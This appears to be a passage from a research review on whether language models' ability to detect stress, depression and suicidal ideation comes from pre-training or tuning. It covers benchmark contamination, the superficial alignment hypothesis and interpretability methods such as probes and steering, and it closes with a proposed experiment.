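Judges who trained on a shared manual or scale agreed well. Those who used their own judgement agreed much less. Zero-shot models mostly work without such a manual, so we should expect some disagreement with the labels, as we would from a competent person without the manual. The clinicians' judgements in Drożdż's study make it especially hard to treat a single expert's opinion as the standard, although the study's diagnoses rested on much fuller assessments by four other clinicians.

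The reply works less well for errors that all go the same way. When clinicians disagree because each is unsure, their errors partly cancel out in a consensus. The GPT models' errors didn't cancel out when Holley and colleagues combined the models. The clinicians' consensus put 55 entries at no risk and 20 at low risk, whereas the combined model put 31 at no risk and 40 at low risk. It rated at least 24 entries as showing some suicidal ideation where most of the clinicians saw none.

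That bias had little effect on decisions about whether to intervene, and it is smaller in the later models. GPT-3.5 recognised only 47% of the entries that called for no intervention, while the four later models recognised between 87% and 92%. Models differed from clinicians more starkly on personality disorders. The six clinicians hardly agreed with one another, but whenever one of them diagnosed borderline personality disorder, the diagnosis was right. More than a quarter of the models' borderline diagnoses were wrong, and combining the verdicts of all 16 models would still have missed nearly every patient with narcissistic personality disorder.

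## Did the ability come from pre-training?

Even if a small model has the concept of stress and applies it when labelling posts, the fourth premise of the inference still needs support, because the model could have acquired the concept after pre-training. Jia and colleagues describe their zero-shot test as assessing "intrinsic understanding without any task-specific training". They did no such training themselves, but Google, Meta, Alibaba and Microsoft had instruction-tuned the models before releasing them. These companies have not published all their tuning data, so outsiders can't tell whether it included posts labelled for stress.

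### A smaller model ahead of larger ones

The zero-shot results of Xu and colleagues suggest that the kind of tuning can matter as much as size. FLAN-T5 is a version of T5, a model that Google had pre-trained on web text. Google tuned it on a large collection of language tasks phrased as instructions, including sentiment tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. LLaMA2 and GPT-3.5 are much larger, but their developers tuned them partly for conversation. These are averages over the six mental health tasks, in balanced accuracy:

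| | Parameters | Plain prompt | Best prompt for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 11 billion | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA2 | 70 billion | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 0.53 | 0.59 |

With the plain prompt, FLAN-T5 was one point ahead of LLaMA2 and four ahead of GPT-3.5.

Tuning may have taught FLAN-T5 part of the task, since a model trained to sort reviews into positive and negative needs to learn little more to sort posts into distressed and calm. Alternatively, all three models may have learned about stress and depression in pre-training, and tuning only made FLAN-T5 better at using that knowledge in a test with a fixed set of answers.

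The last column gives some support to the second explanation. With the best prompt for each task, GPT-3.5 gained six points and LLaMA2 four, while FLAN-T5 gained almost nothing and fell behind both. The context Xu and colleagues added to the prompts didn't explain the concepts, so GPT-3.5 must already have had whatever it used. Part of the gain may be due to luck in picking the best prompt.

FLAN-T5's lead was also uneven. On stress it scored 0.659, behind GPT-3.5 at 0.685 and LLaMA2 at 0.720. LLaMA2 beat it on four of the six tasks, and FLAN-T5 had the higher average only because of the five-level suicide task, which covered just 100 users and where it scored 0.418 against 0.261. The three models also differ in architecture and pre-training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning.

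### Does tuning draw out knowledge or add it?

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that tuning mostly draws out what a model already knows. Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after turning a base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 examples. They wrote that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If the hypothesis is right, Jia and colleagues can attribute the ability to pre-training even though they tested tuned models.

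Xu and colleagues found something similar when they tuned Alpaca on different amounts of mental health data. After training many times on about a hundred examples, 1% of the training set, the model beat its zero-shot score on five of the six tasks. With 5%, it did so on all six. A hundred examples seem too few to teach a model what depression and suicidal ideation are, but they could easily teach it how to answer.

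Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make the hypothesis precise by measuring the length of programs. Let $C(T_\delta)$ be the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of $\delta$ on task $T$, and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ the length of the shortest one that may also use a model with weights $\theta$. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

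$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a long program without a pre-trained model but only a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested this on mathematics, translation and following instructions. For some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough to adapt a model to perform strongly. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pre-trained typically took megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training (instruction tuning and any later stages) shortened the program by several orders of magnitude. A gigabyte program could teach a model a good deal, so this result supports the hypothesis less than the 151-kilobyte figure suggests.

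The definition also limits what the stress test can show. A program can't have a negative length, so $I(T_\delta; \theta)$ can't be larger than $C(T_\delta)$. On Dreaddit, a few lines of code that count "I" and "my" would probably reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.70, by the estimate given earlier. A score of 0.70 therefore shows that a model contains at most a few hundred bytes of information about the task, whichever stage of training they came from.

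*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability the model did not acquire in pre-training. That may be true of difficult mathematics, but it can't be true of sorting Dreaddit posts as well as the small models do. The word counter described earlier beat all five after learning only from labelled posts, with no pre-training. A company that included similar posts in its tuning data could have taught its model at least as much.

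The main evidence that training teaches models to do well on particular kinds of test comes from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024). The study compared 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the same amount of computation in pre-training, models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then tuned every model on the same data for each kind of task, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions and 600,000 mathematics problems, and the newer models' lead disappeared. It seems that only the newer models had already been trained on similar tasks.

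The newer models' lead on MMLU also disappeared, without any tuning, when the researchers checked which answer had the highest probability as a continuation of the question instead of asking for the answer's letter. The newer models were therefore better at multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily have more knowledge. Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis would expect this. But it also means practice can raise a score considerably without adding knowledge, so a higher zero-shot score on stress is poor evidence that a model learned more about stress in pre-training.

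Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend training all models on the same task data before comparing them. A follow-up paper, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025), proposes making this a standard part of testing. Xu and colleagues in effect did this for two models. FLAN-T5 led Alpaca by 11 points zero-shot, but by only 2.5 after both were tuned on the same mental health data. (Their text gives 1.4, but averaging their six scores for each model gives a gap of 2.5.) Most of FLAN-T5's advantage may therefore have come from better preparation for this kind of task. Noisy labels could also have narrowed the gap, because they limit how high either model can score.

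### What mental health forums add to pre-training

If models learn about stress and depression in pre-training, more text on those subjects should help. In *MentalBERT*, an early experiment of this kind, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2021) continued pre-training BERT and its relative RoBERTa on 13.7 million sentences from seven Reddit forums, including r/depression, r/SuicideWatch and r/Anxiety. At this stage the models had no labels and only predicted missing words. Ji and colleagues then trained the resulting models, MentalBERT and MentalRoBERTa, on labelled posts and compared them with the originals.

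On Dreaddit, the F1 score rose from 80.6 for RoBERTa to 81.8 for MentalRoBERTa, a difference of about nine posts out of 715. Across all eight datasets, the average gain was 0.6 points, and on two of them the score fell. Alqahtani, Kayi and Diab (2025), in *StressRoBERTa*, repeated the comparison on Dreaddit, and both models scored 81. Their own model, further pre-trained on 108 million words from people reporting depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, also scored 81.

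Differences of a point or so can easily be noise. Kua, Hasan and colleagues (*No Transformer Beats Six Covariates*, 2026) used MentalBERT and BERT to predict adults' depressive symptoms from essays the adults had written at age 11. MentalBERT scored five points lower than BERT in one training run, but slightly higher on average across five runs with a longer training schedule.

The small gains might mean that ordinary pre-training had already taught RoBERTa most of what the forums could add, which would support Jia and colleagues' case. But Ji and colleagues trained every model on labelled posts before testing it, and those posts could have made up for whatever RoBERTa lacked. Pre-training on forum text may help more when labels are scarce. In the suicide-severity test by Krishnan and colleagues, where the classifiers had few examples of ideation to learn from, MentalBERT reached a macro-F1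 of 0.487, while the word counter and a version of BERT pre-trained on medical text both scored about 0.40. Including ordinary BERT in such a test would show how much of the difference is due to the forum text.

MentalRoBERTa may have been trained on some of SDCNL's posts before Xu and colleagues tested it on that dataset. The posts come from r/SuicideWatch and r/depression. Ji and colleagues collected pre-training data from both forums and describe no step to remove posts that appear in test sets.

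### Had the models already seen the test?

This problem is called contamination, though *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the field has no agreed definition of it. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) distinguishes two forms: the training data may include the test items with their labels, or other labelled examples of the same task, such as Dreaddit's 2,838 training posts. A model that has seen those other examples may have learned to recognise stress in general, but from labels rather than ordinary text.

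A model may also have seen the test posts without their labels. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) treats this as a separate case and warns that it could still make zero-shot results misleading.

Dreaddit and CSSRS-Suicide have been online with their labels since 2019, and SDCNL since 2021. Ji and colleagues also printed a download link for Dreaddit. The five small models all came out in 2024, so their developers could have collected any of the three datasets, deliberately or by accident. Whether they did is unknown, because none of the developers has released its full training data and there seems to be no published search for these datasets in open corpora.

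A little more is known about FLAN-T5's training data. FLAN-T5 is a tuned version of T5, which Google pre-trained on C4, a collection of web pages from April 2019. Dreaddit came out later that year, so C4 can't include its labels, though it could include the original posts, which date from 2017 and 2018. The later tuning could have included the labels.

Each SDCNL label is the name of the forum where the post appeared, so any copy of a Reddit page that shows both the post and its forum contains a test item and its answer. A model could have been trained on the labelled test posts even if its training data didn't include the dataset itself. Dreaddit and CSSRS-Suicide don't have this problem, because ordinary Reddit pages don't contain their labels.

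Having seen a test item once doesn't mean that a model remembers it. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites findings that memorisation increases with the size of the model and with how often the text appears in the training data. That makes it a less likely explanation for the small models than for GPT-4. Their scores are also low for models that know the answers, though partial memory could produce them. If a model remembers the labels of a share $m$ of the test posts and guesses on the rest, its expected score on a balanced test is

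$$s = m + \frac{1-m}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = 2s - 1$$

For the small models' average of 0.64 on stress, $m$ is 0.28, or about 200 of Dreaddit's 715 test segments. Nothing suggests that models of this size remember that many, but we can't rule it out from the score alone. Training on other labelled examples seems a more serious possibility, since a model can benefit from it without remembering any particular post.

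### Testing a base model against its tuned version

The most direct way to separate pre-training from tuning is to give the same posts to a base model and its tuned version. A base model may not answer a question, so the experimenter would have it continue a text made up of the post and "Is the poster stressed? Answer:", then compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word. Ranking the posts by that comparison gives an AUROC, which doesn't depend on the model's threshold. If the base model ranks the posts as well as the tuned one, it learned in pre-training what the test requires. If it ranks them no better than chance, even with a few examples in the prompt, the tuned version probably learned the task during tuning.

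Nobody seems to have published a comparison of base and tuned models on stress or suicidal ideation. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of what models know about real-world statistical distributions, compared six tuned models with their base versions. The tuned model did as well or better in every case, and on some tasks the score rose from zero.

A model can score zero because it didn't answer in the right form. In the mental health tests by Zhang and colleagues, models with about a billion parameters often failed to return the required 0 or 1. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to 0 and 1 would largely avoid this problem.

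Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their tuned versions on two other yes-or-no judgements. Tuning made the models worse at judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. It lowered $d'$, the measure of how well a judge separates two classes, by an average of 0.34, or about seven percentage points of accuracy for a judge near chance. Several base models were also bad at judging whether statements containing a negation were true, and tuning corrected this. The base models' internal activity already distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly, so in this case tuning mostly helped the models use a distinction they already represented.

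Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of the authorship task, all news texts, to a model's tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became systematically wrong on chat messages. Including a similar number of posts labelled for stress in a model's tuning data might likewise raise its score on Dreaddit without giving it a general ability to recognise stress.

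This kind of comparison is less informative if a "base" model's pre-training has already prepared it for instructions or tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers put instruction data into pre-training, and that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pre-training data partly by how well models then did on benchmarks. Three of the five small models that Jia and colleagues tested come from these families. If such a base model recognised stress, it would have learned to do so in pre-training, but not necessarily from ordinary text. Pythia would be a safer choice, because its developers used an older, public corpus that probably contains few test-like tasks. However, it is a much weaker model. Before tuning, every version of Pythia scored at chance on MMLU, so a poor result on stress might not apply to better models.

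### Searching the training data

If a developer has released its training corpus, researchers can search it for the test posts. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool that finds exact matches in text collections the size of the internet. The paper identifies several ways test items get into training data. Some benchmarks take their questions from the web, and blogs and papers reprint test items as examples. Both apply to Dreaddit, because its posts come from Reddit and Turcan and McKeown printed several of them. Crawlers can also collect the dataset itself. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) reports that C4 contained the test sets of several benchmarks, crawled from the code-sharing site GitHub.

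If the search finds a test post next to its label, that proves the post was in the corpus, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that it was absent. Li and Flanigan note that a change of file format can hide a match. The search could also miss posts from these datasets because Dreaddit splits longer posts into segments and CSSRS-Suicide combines many posts by the same user.

Even a match between the test and the training data doesn't show that the overlap affected the score. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of French and English models, reports that deliberately adding test sets to the last part of training changed the scores substantially. The paper considers such intensive leakage unlikely to happen by accident. It also examines OLMo-2's open training data for accidental leakage and concludes that the model may have gained slightly from exact matches on one test, but it could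 not tell whether leakage explained all the differences between models.

For Dreaddit, a researcher could divide the test segments into those that appear in OLMo's corpus and those that don't, then compare the model's accuracy on the two groups. If the groups were the same size, the gap would have to be about seven points to be distinguishable from chance. The result would apply only to OLMo, because nobody can search the full corpora behind the models that Jia and colleagues tested.

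### Using posts the model cannot have seen

A model can't have memorised posts that are newer than its training data. Li and Flanigan used this to test 12 models, from GPT-3 to Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets. Their baseline always gave the most common label. The models beat it far more often on datasets released before their training data were collected than on later ones. Li and Flanigan also asked the models to produce training examples for each task, and took success as a sign that the model had seen some. After both checks, 51 pairs of a model and a dataset showed no sign of contamination, and the model was significantly better than the baseline in only one of them.

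The result of 1 in 51 is probably weak evidence about current models, which are far better than many of those tested. At face value, it counts against the claim about pre-training, because it suggests that zero-shot ability mostly disappears when contamination does. But the method excludes capable models. A model that follows instructions well can make up a plausible example of a task it has never practised (most chatbots could write a stressed post on request), and Li and Flanigan didn't require the examples to match real ones. Many of the remaining pairs involved old models without instruction tuning, and the open models stayed close to the baseline on older datasets too.

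Private text can test for memorisation as well as recent text can, and several studies described earlier used it. GPT models did clearly better than chance on Lho and colleagues' hospital records and on Holley and colleagues' newly written journal entries. These texts are very unlikely to have been in the models' training data, so the models can detect depression and suicide risk better than chance without having memorised the answers.

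These results don't show when the models learned the tasks. All of the models were tuned, possibly on other labelled examples of the same tasks. New posts may also be easier or harder than old ones, so a lower score on new posts wouldn't prove that a model had memorised the old ones. Li and Flanigan dealt with this by training other models on each dataset and checking that they did equally well on old and new datasets. For stress, a researcher could collect recent posts from Dreaddit's forums, have people label them by the original instructions, and check whether they are harder by using a word-count classifier trained on the old posts. Running this test on a base model would come closest to testing Jia and colleagues' claim.

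### Relating accuracy to frequency

If a model learns about things from ordinary text, it should know more about those that the text mentions often. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues tested this with trivia questions in a paper first posted in 2022. For each question, they counted the pre-training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from about 25% on questions with ten such documents to over 55% on questions with ten thousand. When they retrained a smaller model without some of those documents, it did worse on the corresponding questions, which is strong evidence that the model had learned the answers in pre-training.

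A single score for stress can't show whether accuracy rises with a concept's frequency in the training data, because that requires comparing many concepts. The 109 psychiatric concepts that Frydman-Gani and colleagues looked for in clinical notes would be a better test. A researcher could check whether a model with public training data recognises common concepts, such as guilt, more accurately than rare ones, such as hypothymia.

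A positive result wouldn't show that the model has the concept, because a model that only associates words with labels would also do better on concepts that appear more often in its training data. Common concepts may also be easier to recognise, and they are probably common in the tuning data too.

Retraining a model without the relevant text would avoid the first two problems, but for stress it's hard to say which text is relevant. A program can search for the name of a trivia answer, whereas people describe stress in many ways, often without using the word. Removing all of those descriptions would also remove much of what people write about work, money and family.

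## What can the model's internal activity show?

Because two models can give the same answers for different reasons, even well-chosen posts don't show how a model reached its answers. Researchers therefore also study the network's internal activity between the post and the answer.

Researchers can examine the internal activity of any model whose weights are public, including the five small models that Jia and colleagues tested. A model processes text in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, has 16 layers, and each computes 2,048 numbers per token. If a model has internalised stress in the strongest of the four senses, some pattern in these numbers should vary with whether the writer is stressed and help to cause the model's answer.

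### Reading a label from the activations

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input instead of words. To build one for stress, a researcher runs a few hundred labelled posts through the model and records the activations at one layer, usually for the last token, because by then the model has read the whole post. The researcher then fits a weight $w_i$ for each activation $x_i$, so that

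$$P(\text{stressed}) = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

is high for stressed posts and low for the rest ($\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1). The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe rates a writer as more stressed the further the post lies along it. The model itself doesn't change.

Finally, the researcher tests the probe on new posts. This step is essential because there are often more activations per post than there are posts, and a linear probe can then almost always fit any labels, even random ones. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026), for example, some probes learned from 320 posts about self-harm, with 3,072 activations for each post.

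Even on new text, a probe may score well because of what it learned itself rather than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed an older language model, ELMo, for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. No language model could have learned these tags in training, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag.

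| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network could have got most of its score by memorising words, so the linear probe's result is better evidence about ELMo.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, describes a control that gives each input a random label. This works for words because they recur in new sentences, but a post usually appears only once, so random labels for posts would leave any probe at chance on new ones. For posts, the random labels should instead follow something that recurs, such as the topic. For example, posts about rent could be labelled "yes" and posts about exams "no". If the probe learns these labels as easily as it learned stress, it could have got its original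 score by recognising topics.

The text used to test a probe also has to differ enough from the text used to train it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to detect which of 15 emotions a character was feeling, even when the character hid it. On dialogues set aside from the same collection, the probe was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion, and the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues.

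A probe that passes all these checks shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Activations contain much information that doesn't affect a given answer. For example, a probe might recover the writer's dialect even if dialect plays no part in the model's judgement of stress.

### Changing the activations

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activations while the model is working. They can strengthen or weaken the direction by adding a multiple of it,

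$$x \leftarrow x + \beta v$$

where $v$ is the direction and $\beta$ sets the size and sign of the change. They can remove it altogether (ablation), or copy in the activations from another text (activation patching). If $v$ represents stress, then raising it on a calm post should move the answer towards "stressed", and lowering it on a stressed post should do the opposite.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, ran a test of this kind based on appraisal theory, the psychological theory that emotions come from how people evaluate their situation, such as whether it is pleasant and who caused it. The researchers fitted directions for these evaluations using descriptions of events that people had rated themselves. In Llama-3.2-1B, strengthening the direction for "someone else caused this" made the model answer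 "anger" more often, and weakening it made the model answer "guilt" more often. Strengthening the direction for pleasantness led to more answers of "joy" and "pride". These effects appeared at layer 9. The same changes gave implausible answers in earlier layers and had no effect in late ones.

The result is useful for studying stress because Dreaddit's annotators looked for doubt about coping, which is close to an appraisal. A researcher could look for a direction in the model's activity that represents "I can handle this" and check whether reducing activity along it makes the model call a calm writer stressed. But Tak and colleagues tested tuned models, so their results don't show that pre-training alone would be enough.

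Interventions can make a model seem to use a direction that it doesn't use, or seem not to need information that it does need. A large enough push takes the activations outside their normal range, so a model that breaks down when pushed along a direction may never use that direction in ordinary reading. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know which text was which agreed that steering had shifted the text's emotional tone as intended, but steering towards anger mostly produced garbled profanity. Removing a direction may change nothing because the same information is also stored elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that removing a single direction therefore doesn't test whether a model needs the information. A researcher should fit a new probe after the removal to check whether any of the information is left.

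### Features from sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the researcher's labels ask for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of directions while using only a few at a time:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is present in a given text. Only a few of the many features are present in any one text. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest. The name is their interpretation, so they still need to test it.

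*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) uses such features to study a task very like the stress test. Seven models, including some base models, classified 9,870 texts zero-shot into six emotions. The texts had been labelled by people who had felt the emotion themselves. The researchers looked for features whose removal lowered the probability of the correct emotion word, and found about 250 per model. In Gemma-2-9B, removing an emotion's features from the last layers changed up to about 80% of previously correct answers, while removing those in the earliest layers changed fewer than 20%.

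These features clearly affect the answers, but it is less clear what they represent. A feature in the last layers that makes "fear" a more likely answer may represent the word the model is about to output rather than the writer's fear. The study also found that emotions share features. Features for disgust tended to be active on the same texts as features for anger (a correlation of 0.48), which may explain why models confuse the two. Stress and anxiety could well overlap in the same way.

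### Emotions without emotion words

Most studies of this kind used texts that name the emotion, so a probe for sadness might detect only the word "devastated". Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tried to rule this out with 96 short scenes that convey an emotion only through events. In one, a woman's table is set for two, with an untouched plate, a man's photograph and an urn. Keeman fitted probes to three base models and their tuned versions, and all six separated the emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999 or 1.000. The probes were slightly worse at telling eight emotions apart, scoring between 0.93 and 0.99. The base model did a little better than its tuned version in all three pairs, which suggests that the ability comes from pre-training.

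Keeman concludes that this refutes keyword spotting, which goes a bit too far. The keyword check used lists of about 20 to 25 words per emotion, and it lets through words like "urn" that strongly suggest grief. Keeman did spread each emotion over three topics, so that grief could also follow a ruined career or a failed relationship, which makes a purely topical explanation less likely. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) also reports that emotion directions are consistent across languages, so they can't depend only on particular English words.

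Keeman's causal test is harder to interpret. It copied activations from a text about one emotion into the processing of a scene about another. The paper defines success as a shift towards the emotion of the first text, and reports success in all 17 attempts. If those shifts occurred, the activations carried the specific emotion. But according to Keeman, they carried only a general signal that something emotional was happening, which helped the model to read the scene correctly.

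Sofroniew and colleagues' main method gives better evidence that a model can represent who is feeling an emotion. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged its activations over each set, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. The resulting vectors responded even when the text named no emotion. For instance, a message about long unemployment and an eviction notice activated the "desperate" vector.

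The model's internal activity also reflected negation and other people's feelings. When a user denied feeling an emotion, early layers still responded to the emotion word, but the response had nearly vanished by the late layers. When a text described two people with different emotions and later referred back to one of them, the representation of that person's emotion became active again, which a word counter can't do. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model considered certain activities also made it prefer them more, and adding the "hostile" vector made it prefer them less. But those effects concern the model's stated preferences, not its judgement of how a writer feels.

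Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far larger than the models in the stress comparison, and it is also tuned. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the construction of the vectors on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using new stories by the same Claude model. Hollowell then extended it to three sizes of Gemma 2, each with and without tuning, in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026). The main line along which the emotions differed matched people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is:

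| Source of the vectors | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Base models, two-thirds of the way through | 0.71 to 0.72 |
| Tuned models, two-thirds of the way through | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| Stored word vectors only | 0.48 to 0.51 |

The small gap between the first two rows supports the view that pre-training supplies most of this structure. The last row, which averages stored word vectors, supports the sceptics. A stored word vector is the fixed list of numbers that a model starts from for each token, before any layer uses context. The average of these vectors over a story depends only on how often each token occurs, so it is a kind of word counting. A fair part of what looks like knowledge of emotion is therefore available from word counts, though the later layers clearly add to it.

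This evidence makes it quite likely that base models of a few billion parameters represent whether a text is pleasant or unpleasant, and probably something about particular emotions. Stress involves unpleasantness, but it also requires the writer to doubt that they can cope. Nobody seems to have tested an internal direction for stress against the definition that Dreaddit's annotators used.

### Depression and self-harm

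Researchers have come closer to suicidal ideation. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, worked with a base model, Gemma-3-27B. They took 51 descriptions of symptoms from diagnostic manuals and questionnaires, and averaged the model's activations for three groups: mood, bodily symptoms and suicidality. They then measured how strongly each of the three vectors was present in 423 other texts from a memoir, a handbook and Reddit, which clinicians had sorted into the same groups. These are the median strengths:

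| Clinicians' label | Mood vector | Bodily vector | Suicidality vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | –0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Bodily symptoms | –0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Suicidality | –0.74 | 0.34 | 1.40 |

The researchers point out that each vector is stronger in the texts it is meant for than in other texts, so the base model's activations carry some information that separates suicidality from other symptoms. But the suicidality vector has the highest median in every row, so labelling each text by its strongest vector would classify many texts about low mood or poor sleep as suicidal. The researchers built that vector from only eight descriptions, and it may partly reflect depressive writing in general.

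A single vector for depression separated the same 423 texts from descriptions of happy moments with an AUROC of 0.789. A vector for general negative mood would probably separate them too. The researchers did not intervene on any of these vectors, so their results don't show that the model uses them when it answers a question.

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros probed four small tuned models for self-harm. The probes' AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.82 on one dataset and between 0.92 and 0.97 on a second with cleaner labels. False alarms on the first dataset were mainly posts by mental health advocates, posts that began with a content warning, and descriptions of someone else's crisis. The probes had evidently learned the subject of self-harm better than the difference between writing about it and being at risk. The models might represent that difference in a way that a probe trained on these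 labels wouldn't detect.

A single direction may not capture all the information a probe uses. On the study's second dataset, the probes for Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B both reached an AUROC of about 0.97. The researchers also measured how far apart the two kinds of post lay along the line joining their averages. If the posts follow bell curves of equal width along that line, a separation of $d$ standard deviations gives an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$. This is 0.93 for Llama ($d = 2.08$) but only 0.80 for Gemma ($d = 1.18$). Gemma seems to spread the information over many directions, so removing one of them might have little effect.

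### An experiment on stress

An experiment to test the claim about pre-training should use a base model, ideally one whose training data anyone can search, such as OLMo. It would have four steps.

1. **Find a direction.** Write pairs of posts that share a topic and most of their words but differ in whether the writer is stressed. One pair could be the soup post and the version whose writer has read the same page nine times. Average the activations for each side and subtract. Whatever the two sides share, such as exams and rent, largely cancels out.
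2. **Test it on difficult posts.** These should include implicit stress, denied stress and other people's stress, on topics that the first step didn't use. For suicidal ideation, some of the implicit messages that Li and colleagues generated could serve, once clinicians had checked that they really express it.
3. **Separate it from negative mood.** Build a second direction, $m$, from writers who are sad, angry or grieving but not stressed, compared with neutral ones. Then subtract the part of the stress direction $v$ that lies along it:

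$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot m}{m \cdot m}\, m$$

and check whether $v'$ still distinguishes stressed writers from sad ones.

4. **Intervene.** Add $v'$ while the model reads the soup post, subtract it on stressed posts, and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. Do the same with random directions of equal length.

The intervention should be tested on more than one question. Adding $v'$ should make "yes" more likely for "Is the writer stressed?" and less likely for "Is the writer coping?", and it should hardly affect the answer to "Does the writer have exams?" If "yes" becomes more likely for all three, the direction only biases the model towards "yes", whatever the question.

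The researcher should also choose the layer and the strength of the push using different posts from those used to test its effect. With 40 layers and ten strengths there are 400 combinations, and a few would probably give the desired result by luck.

| Outcome | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| No direction works in the base model, but one does in its tuned version | The model probably learned the distinction in tuning, unless the base model represents it in a form that a linear method misses |
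| The direction works on ordinary posts but fails on the difficult ones | It represents words or topics that go with stress |
| It works on the difficult posts, but $v'$ can't tell stressed writers from sad ones | The model represents distress in general, which is enough for a fair score on Dreaddit |
| $v'$ passes, but changing it doesn't affect the answers | The information is there, but the model doesn't use it for this question or also has it elsewhere |
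| $v'$ passes, and the answers change as predicted | Pre-training gave the model a representation of stress that can drive its judgement |

The last outcome would support Jia and colleagues' claim far better than a zero-shot score does. To check whether the model also relies on this representation for Dreaddit, the researcher could remove $v'$ while the model labels the posts and measure how far its score falls.

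### Topic, tone and understanding

The most common objection to a result like this is that the direction represents something that only accompanies stress. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to classifiers trained to detect suicide risk on Reddit, and found features associated with topics such as immigration, family problems and financial crisis. The method assigns every feature to the topic on which it is most active on average, even if the link is weak. Still, a classifier could plausibly rely on topics like these instead of the writer's state of mind.

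Style can have the same effect. In a pilot for the depression study, the model's internal activity for one questionnaire differed from its activity for all the others, whatever the symptom, because that questionnaire was written as bullet points. The researchers had another language model rewrite every text as plain third-person prose, which removed that difference but may have added new ones. Matched pairs reduce both problems but don't eliminate them, since the stressed version of a post may have shorter sentences or more negations than the calm version.

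The other objection is philosophical and can't be settled by experiments of this kind. A thermostat has an internal state that tracks the temperature and turns on the heating, yet few people would say that it has a concept of cold. A direction that passed every test would be stronger evidence for philosophers who think concepts are mental representations than for those who think they are abilities.

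The thermostat most obviously lacks any connection between cold and other ideas. Experiments can test whether a language model has such connections for stress. Suppose increasing activation along the stress direction also made the model predict that the writer would sleep badly, snap at a flatmate or ask for an extension, even when nobody had asked about stress. The direction would then be playing some of the role that the concept plays in human thought.
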